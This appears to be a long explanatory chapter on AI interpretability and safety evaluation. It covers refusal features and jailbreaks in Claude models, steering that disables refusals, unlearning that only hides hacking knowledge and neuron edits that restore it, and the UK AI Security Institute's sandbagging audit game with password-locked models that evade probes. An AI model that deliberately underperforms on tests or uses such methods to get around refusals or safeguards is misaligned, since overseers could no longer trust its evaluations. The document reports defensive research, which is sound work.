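### One refusal feature and 129 questions

In another study of the same model, a single feature had a much larger role. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

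The model still represented which answers were right, since a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. Normally, certain attention heads use this feature to select an option. Their queries contain a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer, which matches the "correct answer" feature in the keys and draws attention to the right option.

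With the harmful statement, a second pair of features also affected these heads. The query feature is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative, and the key feature responds to harmful phrases. Together they reduce attention, and their match was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The two options then received similar attention, with the wrong one often receiving slightly more. This would explain a score near 50%, since a model that reliably chose the wrong answer would have scored close to zero.

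Steering against the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, and doing so only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. Weakening the harm feature on the right answer did not reliably help. Strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene in more and earlier layers. They suggest that the model may assess harm over many layers before the result reaches the refusal feature.

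An inspector could therefore switch off the refusal at one point, whereas the word "bomb" had several contributors and no feature that combined them. Steering removed an obstacle to using the dangerous knowledge, but the experiment did not test how the model stored the 129 answers, so it doesn't show that the knowledge also had a single location.

Refusal may also be less centralised in other situations. When Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 harmful prompts, they found several dozen features that consistently contributed to refusals and fell into several loose groups. The "refuse and redirect" feature may control only one way of withholding an answer. The base model, which had no training as an assistant, still scored 100% after the harmful statements.

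### What a "weapons" feature shows

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that represent security flaws, backdoors, scam emails and producing biological weapons. They warned against concluding much from this, because a model can know about lies without being able to lie, and be able to lie without doing so. Training on a broad collection of text should be enough to produce such features. The passages that most strongly activated the biological weapons feature discussed in general terms why pathogens might be used as weapons, which takes much less knowledge than making one.

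Steering can provide better evidence. When the researchers set the scam email feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. This shows that the model is able to write scam emails, because anyone can read the result and see that it would work as a scam. The equivalent evidence for a biological weapon would be a correct protocol, which an expert would have to check.

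A feature for a dangerous subject can also be part of a safeguard. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, and a general feature for harmful topics contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for specific dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, which lead to refusal. They suggest that the model learns the specific dangers from ordinary text and that later training connects them to refusal. A model without weapons features might therefore refuse less often.

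A feature's label may be wrong. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the letters of "bomb" separated by spaces. This time the model joined the letters and refused. But the "bomb" feature that seemed to lead to the refusal was more active on an ordinary question about how to detect a bomb, which the model answered. When "bomb" had spaces in it, the model refused that harmless question too, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives.

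When Chen and Lindsey tried more varied prompts, a username containing "bomb" activated one feature in these graphs at 115% of its level on the strongest example text, while a prompt about how to make a bomb reached 89%. The feature had seemed to be about making bombs because its original examples came from too narrow a set of texts.

Looking at what a feature influences can help correct such mistakes. A post from May 2026 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compared two features that both seemed to represent the colour blue. One mainly influenced features for red, green and blue colour codes, and suppressing it didn't change the model's answer to a question about a colour. Suppressing the other changed the answer from "blue" to "red". The same approach might distinguish a feature that recognises weapons as a topic from one the model uses to write instructions.

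### What a silent feature shows

Templeton and colleagues propose investigating whether certain features must be active for a model to give useful advice on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If so, keeping those features inactive would be a strong safeguard. The spelled-word example gives this idea some support, because the features for making a bomb were active when the model began to give information. But they were inactive while it read the prompt, so a monitor would have to watch the whole answer.

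The dictionary would also have to contain all the relevant features, and Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take more compute than training the model. The later transcoders also left part of the activations unexplained:

| Model and dictionary | Features | Active per token | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, autoencoder on one layer | 34 million | under 300 | up to 35% |
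| 18-layer research model, cross-layer transcoder | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, cross-layer transcoder | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Even in the research model, replacing every MLP with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of a set of moderately difficult predictions. Individual graphs are exact only because they include error nodes, which make up the difference but which nobody can interpret. These nodes can also be most common where an inspector most needs an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

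Because of feature splitting, a concept may also have no single feature that covers it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. In a related problem called absorption, a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. A feature for American cities, for example, might then respond to every American city except New York and Los Angeles. A feature for dangerous pathogens could have similar gaps, so its inactivity would not rule out the pathogens it leaves out.

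Sometimes a model behaves as it does because a feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, which are active by default and which familiar names suppress. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the information to answer, it may make up an answer. An ordinary attribution graph includes only active features, so it leaves out the suppressed ones. A researcher can add them, but must first suspect which of tens of millions of features matter.

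Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs explain only a small part of what the model was doing. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers at several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

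One major reason for the failures is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to a given token. In the spelled-word case, this left the main cause of the delayed refusal out of the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the features for the start of a sentence while keeping attention frozen, the model still refused. When they let attention change, it kept complying.

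Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They write a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key, much as VPD does with pairs of subcomponents. The study of 129 questions relied on this kind of analysis because its refusal feature worked by changing where the heads attended.

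For the extension, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to autoencoders on the residual stream, so influences that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. Tokens also compete for a head's attention, and researchers still have to search by hand for why a head did not attend to one. To change the model's answer in one example, the team had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

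## Hacking knowledge that remains after unlearning

The refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku affected whether the model used its knowledge but left that knowledge in place. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, so that no prompt can bring it out. After unlearning, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is only hidden and the model still has a latent capability.

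### How developers measure and train forgetting

Researchers usually test for remaining hacking knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,987 questions on cybersecurity (WMDP-cyber), 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The cyber questions cover software vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that some of them come from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Researchers also run MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to check that the model hasn't lost other abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still described the ideal unlearned model as one that scores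 about 25% on WMDP and keeps its original MMLU score.

That target is slightly too low. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated a sample of 128 WMDP-cyber questions and judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. The model in that study began with a score of 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

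(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

A model that falls all the way to 25% has therefore probably lost, or stopped showing, some ordinary computing knowledge as well.

Unlearning normally uses two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. A simple method called gradient difference adjusts the weights to minimise

L_retain − L_forget

where L is the model's prediction error on each set. The first term preserves performance on the retain set, and the second rewards mistakes on the forget set. Gradient ascent, an older method, uses only the second term. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, compared the two on facts about celebrities in Llama 3.2 3B. Both lowered accuracy on the forget set from 92% to zero. But gradient ascent also cut accuracy on the retained facts from 89% to 58%, whereas gradient difference cut it only to 81%.

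Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe several alternatives in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's activations on the forget set while keeping its activations on other text close to the original. A task vector is the change in weights that comes from training a model on a subject, and subtracting it should remove the model's knowledge of that subject.

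The training objectives reward a change in a model's outputs, or in its activations on certain texts, so a model can satisfy them either by losing a fact or by learning not to state it. A low test score is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting its activations while it ran, without changing any weights. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The model would nearly have met the usual target for unlearning, although all its knowledge was still in the weights.

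### Where a fact sits

For several years, many researchers believed that a fact had a definite place in the network. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) traces the belief that most knowledge is in the MLP layers to work by Geva and colleagues in 2021 and Dai and colleagues in 2022. Meng and colleagues narrowed the search to particular layers in 2022 with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) still uses it to choose which layers to change:

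1. Run the model on a prompt such as "*One Hundred Years of Solitude* was written by" and record the probability of the right answer.
2. Corrupt the model's representation of the subject (here, the title of the novel), which lowers that probability.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but restore the original activations of one MLP layer, and measure how far the probability recovers.

Suppose the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.05, and restoring one layer raises it to 0.30. The effect of that layer is then 0.25. *ZeroUnlearn* averaged such effects over 1,000 prompts and found that the largest came from neighbouring layers.

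According to *LACUNA* (2026), Hase and colleagues (2023) and Lee and colleagues (2025) found that targeting the parameters identified by localisation methods does not explain whether editing or unlearning succeeds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked equally well. A likely reason is that a fact passes through many parts of the network on its way to the output, and changing any of them can stop the answer. Causal tracing finds a place where restoring the information helps recover the answer, but other places may hold it too.

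Some newer results favour the older view. In *KUDA* (2026), unlearning worked much better in layers where the MLP had a strong causal effect than in layers where attention did. *QR-Erase* (2026) found task-specific information mostly in a small subset of layers, and limiting the removal to those layers did less damage elsewhere. Both papers evaluated their choice of layers largely by how much the model forgot and how much else it kept. But if unlearning mostly hides knowledge, the layers that do best on those measures may be the ones where knowledge is easiest to hide. Comparing localisation methods with each other also shows only whether they agree, so *LACUNA* offers a testbed in which the location of the knowledge is known from the start.

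Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons that contributed to a fact until the model got the fact wrong. This took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of their 18 test facts, according to a Chinese press account of their work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, judging by the words that the Jacobian lens showed them promoting. Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are "distributed" but "still readable".

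One of the facts was that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. As Shone and Dunlap removed more of the neurons involved in a fact, the probability of the right answer fell gradually. In this case the model eventually named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A simple model with invented scores shows how that could happen:

| What the neurons represent | Support for García Márquez | Support for Borges |
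|---|---|---|
| Famous authors | 1 | 2 |
| Latin American literature | 3 | 3 |
| This particular novel | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

Removing half of the support that comes from the novel leaves García Márquez ahead of Borges by 6 to 5, so the answer doesn't change. Removing all of it puts Borges ahead by 5 to 4. The other neurons still support a Latin American author, so the model gives the one that fits best. Shone and Dunlap suspect that language models make some false statements this way, when one piece of knowledge is missing and the rest supports a plausible substitute.

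Neurons for Latin American literature are also useful for many other facts, which makes it difficult to remove that knowledge cleanly. Similarly, the neuron that promotes "John" for a password-cracking program also does so for a Gospel, so deleting it to remove the hacking fact could damage the biblical one. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested this by controlling, during training, how much structure the knowledge to be forgotten shared with the model's other knowledge. More sharing led to more collateral damage. An unlearning method that has to protect the MMLU score may therefore leave shared neurons intact and suppress the answers they produce.

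### Twenty-three models after unlearning

In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap examined public checkpoints (saved versions of models) that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber. 凤凰网 reports that there were 23. Some scored close to 25% on the usual test, in which the model chooses a letter from A to D.

Shone and Dunlap also scored the models by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers, rather than to their letters. For the harmless question about file permissions, the options might be "cp", "chmod", "ls" and "mv". A model could give all four letters the same probability, which looks like guessing, but still give the text "chmod" the highest probability. That model still associates the command with its purpose but has lost the ability to choose the right letter.

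On this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Random ranking would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time. Some right answers may rank high merely because they are more natural phrases than the alternatives, so a model trained without any text about cybersecurity would make a useful comparison. Planning an attack also takes much more skill than ranking an answer first.

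Shone and Dunlap then compared the neurons of each unlearned model with those of the original and found that the methods hid knowledge in two main ways. One resembles a backdoor, which is a trained response to a particular trigger. In this case, text about cybersecurity triggers the altered neurons to disrupt the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seem to work this way.

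The other way is to block the answer near the output. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) or TAR (a method designed to resist later tampering), the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and later layers lowered its score. Neurons that are normally active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times stronger, or up to hundreds of times stronger in the TAR models.

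In several checkpoints, returning a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons (about one in ten thousand) to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In the study of recall, a single fact usually depended on more neurons than this, and WMDP-cyber covers many facts.

Copying neurons from the original model might put erased knowledge back, but another experiment mostly avoids this problem. In models trained with the unlearning methods K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one overall direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that shift, the share of questions for which the models ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't hold the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so the unlearned models must already have contained the knowledge.

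The same experiment shows that scoring by answer text can underestimate how much knowledge remains. With the shift in place, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first less than half the time, which alone would have suggested that much of the knowledge was gone. The nine checkpoints outside the group of 14 may therefore have kept more knowledge than their rankings indicate. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

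### Erased or outweighed

Yang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier by a different route. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability:

contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the activation and P is the probability of the answer. The term "neuron" covers any single number in the attention and MLP layers. A positive contribution supports the answer and a negative one opposes it.

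Suppose three neurons contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a fact, for a total of 6. Unlearning could reduce all three to zero, or it could leave them unchanged and create a fourth that contributes −6. The total is zero either way, but in the second case the fact returns as soon as something disturbs the fourth neuron. Yang and colleagues compared contributions before and after unlearning and found that, for most methods, the negative ones grew considerably more than the positive ones shrank. They call the new opposing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

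To check this, they retrained the unlearned models briefly, either on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 unrelated instructions. They then tested other facts that the models had stopped answering correctly, so accuracy started at zero. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were:

| Unlearning method | After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts | After retraining on unrelated instructions |
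|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 33% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 13% |

SSIUU, the paper's own method, adds a penalty for increasing negative contributions. Guessing on these questions gives about 33%, so a model that starts with every answer wrong will drift towards that level if retraining only makes its answers more random. Only scores well above 33% are good evidence that knowledge came back. By that standard, retraining on unrelated instructions did not clearly bring knowledge back in Llama, but it did return a Qwen 2.5 model trained with gradient ascent to 64%.

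Retraining and testing need to use separate facts, because otherwise the retraining could simply have taught the model the answers. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

In very small networks, researchers can read the weights and see what unlearning changed. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each requiring a certain group of inputs to be on. Each clause stands for a piece of knowledge, and its pattern is visible in the first layer. The researchers made the networks stop recognising one clause, compared its pattern with the original, and retrained the networks for up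 to 60 passes through data that did not include that clause.

| Method | Change in the pattern (0 = none, 1 = unrelated to the original) | Networks that recovered the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors had barely changed the pattern, even though the networks no longer recognised the clause. During recovery, the weights retraced almost exactly the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift would not explain.

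Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, using only data without the unwanted clause. The new network arranged its weights differently and did not recover the clause unless it trained on that clause alone. This is the clearest example of removal among these studies, and distillation here works much like filtering the training data. The networks had only two layers and learned only a few clauses, so the result may not hold for language models, where one piece of knowledge can support many others.

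An easier check is to ask for the same knowledge in another way. An unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. Qian and colleagues built questions with six logical forms and measured forgetting as the relative fall in accuracy on each. Unlearning with task vectors in Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions and 63.5% on questions that linked two facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Some other methods barely reduced accuracy even on direct questions, so the variation in their scores is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge.

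Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also found that models could pass standard tests of forgetting but still recall the information when given changed questions and carefully chosen prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports a worst-case recovery rate of 84.3%.

### Looking for the part that hides the rest

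An inspector trying to locate the hacking knowledge would have to find many groups of neurons across the model, many of which are also used for harmless facts. The part that suppresses the knowledge can be much smaller. An inspector who finds and disables it in a test copy can learn much of what the model knows by asking ordinary questions, without locating each fact. This test gives only a minimum estimate of the model's knowledge, because restoring a few dozen neurons brought back only some of the answers.

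Finding the altered neurons is easiest for someone who has the model from before unlearning, as the developer does. Shone and Dunlap found them by comparing the model before and after unlearning. An outside inspector with only the final version would have to look for signs such as neurons that are hundreds of times more active than usual, and a gentler method of suppression might leave no such sign.

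A part of the network that suppresses hacking knowledge is strong evidence that the knowledge remains after unlearning. A search that finds no such part is only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the suppression might be spread across many neurons that each changed only slightly. A model that has never gone through unlearning also has no such part, however much hacking knowledge it contains.

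Developers could also make the detector less reliable by training against it. SSIUU penalises growth in negative contributions, so a low level of them in a model trained with it does not prove that the knowledge is gone. The retraining results are better evidence, because SSIUU does not optimise for them directly.

Whether unlearning removed the hacking knowledge or only suppressed it matters more when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone with the skill to find the suppressing part can then disable it. The developer therefore needs evidence of removal before release. If people can reach the model only through a company's service, they cannot edit its neurons, so a block that holds up against varied prompts gives real protection.

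## The UK AI Security Institute's search for hidden capabilities

After unlearning, a model can fail a test of something it can still do. A dishonest developer might also train a model to underperform, or a model might recognise a test and deliberately do worse. These are all forms of sandbagging, which could lead to the release of a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a contest to test whether inspectors could detect sandbagging.

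### A contest with five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four researchers prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size tried to work out which ones were sandbagging. The sandbaggers, codenamed Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fine-tuned with a password lock, so they did worse unless the prompt contained a particular string. Researchers can use the password to check what a model can really do. Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test.

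The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign and came from different base models. Each had to score within five points of its base model. The red team disguised the sandbaggers by training them to make the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes. It also gave some of the five models odd but harmless habits that might attract suspicion. The rules did not allow it to train any model against methods that read activations.

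The tests covered general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they knew to be benign, but not with the other four. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%.

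| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They would have got three right by calling every model benign. Their first report named Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". Even their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its general reasoning, where it wasn't sandbagging. The scoring rules probably led them to exaggerate their confidence, but not to suspect the wrong models.

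Yew was a copy of the benign comparison model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook Yew's weak performance for a sign of hidden capabilities. Changing the prompts also misled the team, because irrelevant text sometimes raised the scores of benign models. In an easier trial game, where no model had decoy habits, the team did not suspect any benign model and caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. Much of the later failure therefore seems due to the red team's disguises. Ordinary models also have odd habits, but these are not chosen to mislead inspectors.

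### Training on a single answer

In the second phase, the blue team looked for a question that Claude Opus 4 answered correctly and the model under inspection reliably got wrong. They trained the model on Claude's answer, repeating it up to 64 times, and kept the version that did best on the test. They ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges during the game, so those results come from later work, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

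| Model and test | Before | With password | After one demonstration | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% | During the game |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 45% | 54% | During the game |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 58% | 59% | Afterwards |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 41% | 64% | Afterwards |
| Baobab (benign), science | 55% | – | 65% | During the game |
| Comparison model (benign), general reasoning | 61% | – | 71% | During the game |

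One worked answer can't teach a model to solve dozens of different hacking challenges, so Cedar and Oak must already have had most of this ability. Oak did much better after training on the demonstration than it did with its password. The original Llama model, from which Oak was made, reached 63% after the same training, so the demonstration apparently returned Oak to that model's level. This reasoning doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where Baobab's score rose from 28% to 98%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstrated game.

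Benign models also gain from this training, so a gain is poor evidence of sandbagging. Models often do less than their best on a test without hiding anything, and keeping the best of several versions inflates the gain. But the higher score is the better measure of what a model can do, whether or not it was sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before testing them for dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, so the reason for a low score is still useful to know.

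The demonstration also has to come from the right task. Although training Cedar on a science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points, training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. An inspector must therefore already suspect a particular ability and have a correct example of its use. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not reveal hidden abilities in either model.

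For the hardest tasks, nobody may be able to supply a perfect demonstration. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weaker model as the supervisor. The sandbagging model is first trained to imitate the supervisor's answers, then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the supervisor rates highly. The first step disrupts the sandbagging so that the second has some good answers to reward. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that this recovered 88% to 99% of full performance. The method stops working if the model can tell training from real use, because it can then do well in training and sandbag again afterwards.

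### How a linear probe works

During the first phase, the blue team's only way to look inside the models was the linear probe. A probe takes the activations a₁ to aₙ at one layer and computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

An S-shaped function turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one according to whether it has the property of interest, such as dishonesty.
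2. Run the model on the texts and record its activations at the chosen layer.
3. Adjust the weights w and the offset b to minimise the average of −log p over the texts with the property and −log(1 − p) over those without it. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from relying on accidents of the training texts.
4. Test the probe on new texts and choose a score above which it raises an alarm.

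The model itself doesn't change. A simpler method, called a difference-in-means probe, skips the optimisation in step 3 and sets the weights to the difference between the two groups' average activations.

A probe can detect a signal that is too weak to be useful in any one neuron. Suppose a layer has 10,000 activations, and dishonesty shifts each of them by 0.05 standard deviations. Judging honesty from one activation would be right about 51% of the time. If a probe adds up all 10,000, with signs chosen so that the shifts point the same way, the total shift is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 times the standard deviation of one activation. If the random variations are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is only √10,000 = 100 times that of one activation. The honest and dishonest cases are then five standard deviations apart, and a cutoff halfway between them is right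 99.4% of the time. Real activations are correlated, so the gain is usually smaller.

The labels are needed to set the weights, because the activations alone don't indicate which of the many possible weighted sums represents dishonesty. A probe may also learn any other difference between the honest and dishonest examples, such as length if all the dishonest ones are longer.

Labelled examples of misbehaviour may be scarce, but a few can be enough to train a probe for a simple property. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. When they used ten or fewer positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones instead of an equal number raised by about five percentage points the probability that a probe would score a random positive example above a random negative one.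 Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. However, they warn that spam is a simple concept for a language model and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with new, complex kinds of misbehaviour.

### Probes on Cedar and Oak

The blue team had no labelled examples of sandbagging. They also couldn't collect examples of honest effort from the models under inspection, because they didn't know of any task on which those models were certainly trying their best. So they trained probes for deception in general. They gave each model true and false statements with an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest person, and used the instruction as the label. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would respond to the intention to deceive and not to the falsehood itself.

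The probes gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. These scores were probably the best evidence available in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to use them. The harmless habits of Baobab and Oak also raised the probe scores, and nobody found a clean way to subtract that effect. Maple scored high too, compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. On Oak, the final-layer probe failed a basic check because its scores didn't rise when the blue team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly disregarded it.

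After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, even among equally correct answers. Maple's high scores disappeared when the researchers compared them against a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. But Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

They also trained probes specifically to detect sandbagging. The training data were a smaller model's answers to school mathematics problems, which it had been told to answer either well or badly. These probes reacted to Cedar on the hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe but not on general reasoning, and they did not detect Oak either. Taylor and Bloom write in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that they still don't know why probes failed on Oak.

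They suggest that models trained to imitate a weaker one may have learned to do so automatically, without representing themselves as holding back, which would leave little for a deception probe to detect. A model that decides for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it would have to think about when and how to do so. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probe results vary between models and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

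### Noise and sparse autoencoders, after the game

The researchers tried two more methods only after the blue team had learned which models were sandbagging, so any success with these methods is weak evidence that the blue team could have used them to win.

The first method added random noise to the weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if the mechanism that hides an ability is more fragile than the ability itself, a little noise might improve the score. Taylor and colleagues divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. For models that were only prompted to sandbag, it was typically about 2. Some ratios exceed 1 by luck, because the method keeps the best of many noisy runs.

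The ratio correlated at 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the original Llama, and the relationship was similar with and without the password. Adding noise therefore seems to show that a model could do better, but not whether anyone trained it to do worse. That could still help in estimating capabilities, although a single demonstration gave larger and more reliable gains with less computation.

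The second method used a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on one layer of the original Llama model. A feature labelled as explaining a programming error was among Cedar's ten most active features on all 100 ordinary requests. A feature for rejecting the user's request was among Oak's top ten on 60 of them. Neither was among the most common features in the original model. But on the game's tests, the original model's strongest feature was labelled as explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, even though the model didn't refuse any requests. An inspector could easily have taken this for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers did not run this analysis on the three benign models, which came from other base models, so the method's false-alarm rate is unknown.

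### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 1 model in 20 hides a capability, and a detector catches 90% of those models but also raises an alarm on 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a capability | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Hides nothing | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct. In the game, where two in five models were sandbagging, 86% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a detector can look much better in such a game than in practice. The absence of an alarm is more reliable here, since only 5 of the 860 models that pass are hiding something.

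A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If another detector with the same error rates checked the 140 suspects, about 81% of its alarms would be correct. These error rates are invented for illustration, and ten models across two games are too few to estimate the real rates. But in the game, the same odd habits misled both the probes and the tools for reading transcripts, so combining them would have helped less.

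### When the lock is a single direction

Password-locked models also make it possible to ask how widely the suppression itself is spread. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied this in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions. They recorded the activations on 40 questions with the model answering honestly and again with it sandbagging. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, v, scaled to length 1. They then changed the activations h at one layer while the model was sandbagging:

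h → h + (t − h · v)v

Here t is the average value of h · v in the honest runs. The edit sets the component of h along v to t and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If v is (1, 0) and t is 4, the edit changes h from (2, 5) to (4, 5).

This single change restored most of the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96% of the lost accuracy. The sandbagging came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The edit worked at layers after the model finished writing the sandbagging signal and before it settled on an answer. The ability presumably involved many components, but one direction carried the signal to withhold it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that the same kind of edit can bring out as much ability as further training.

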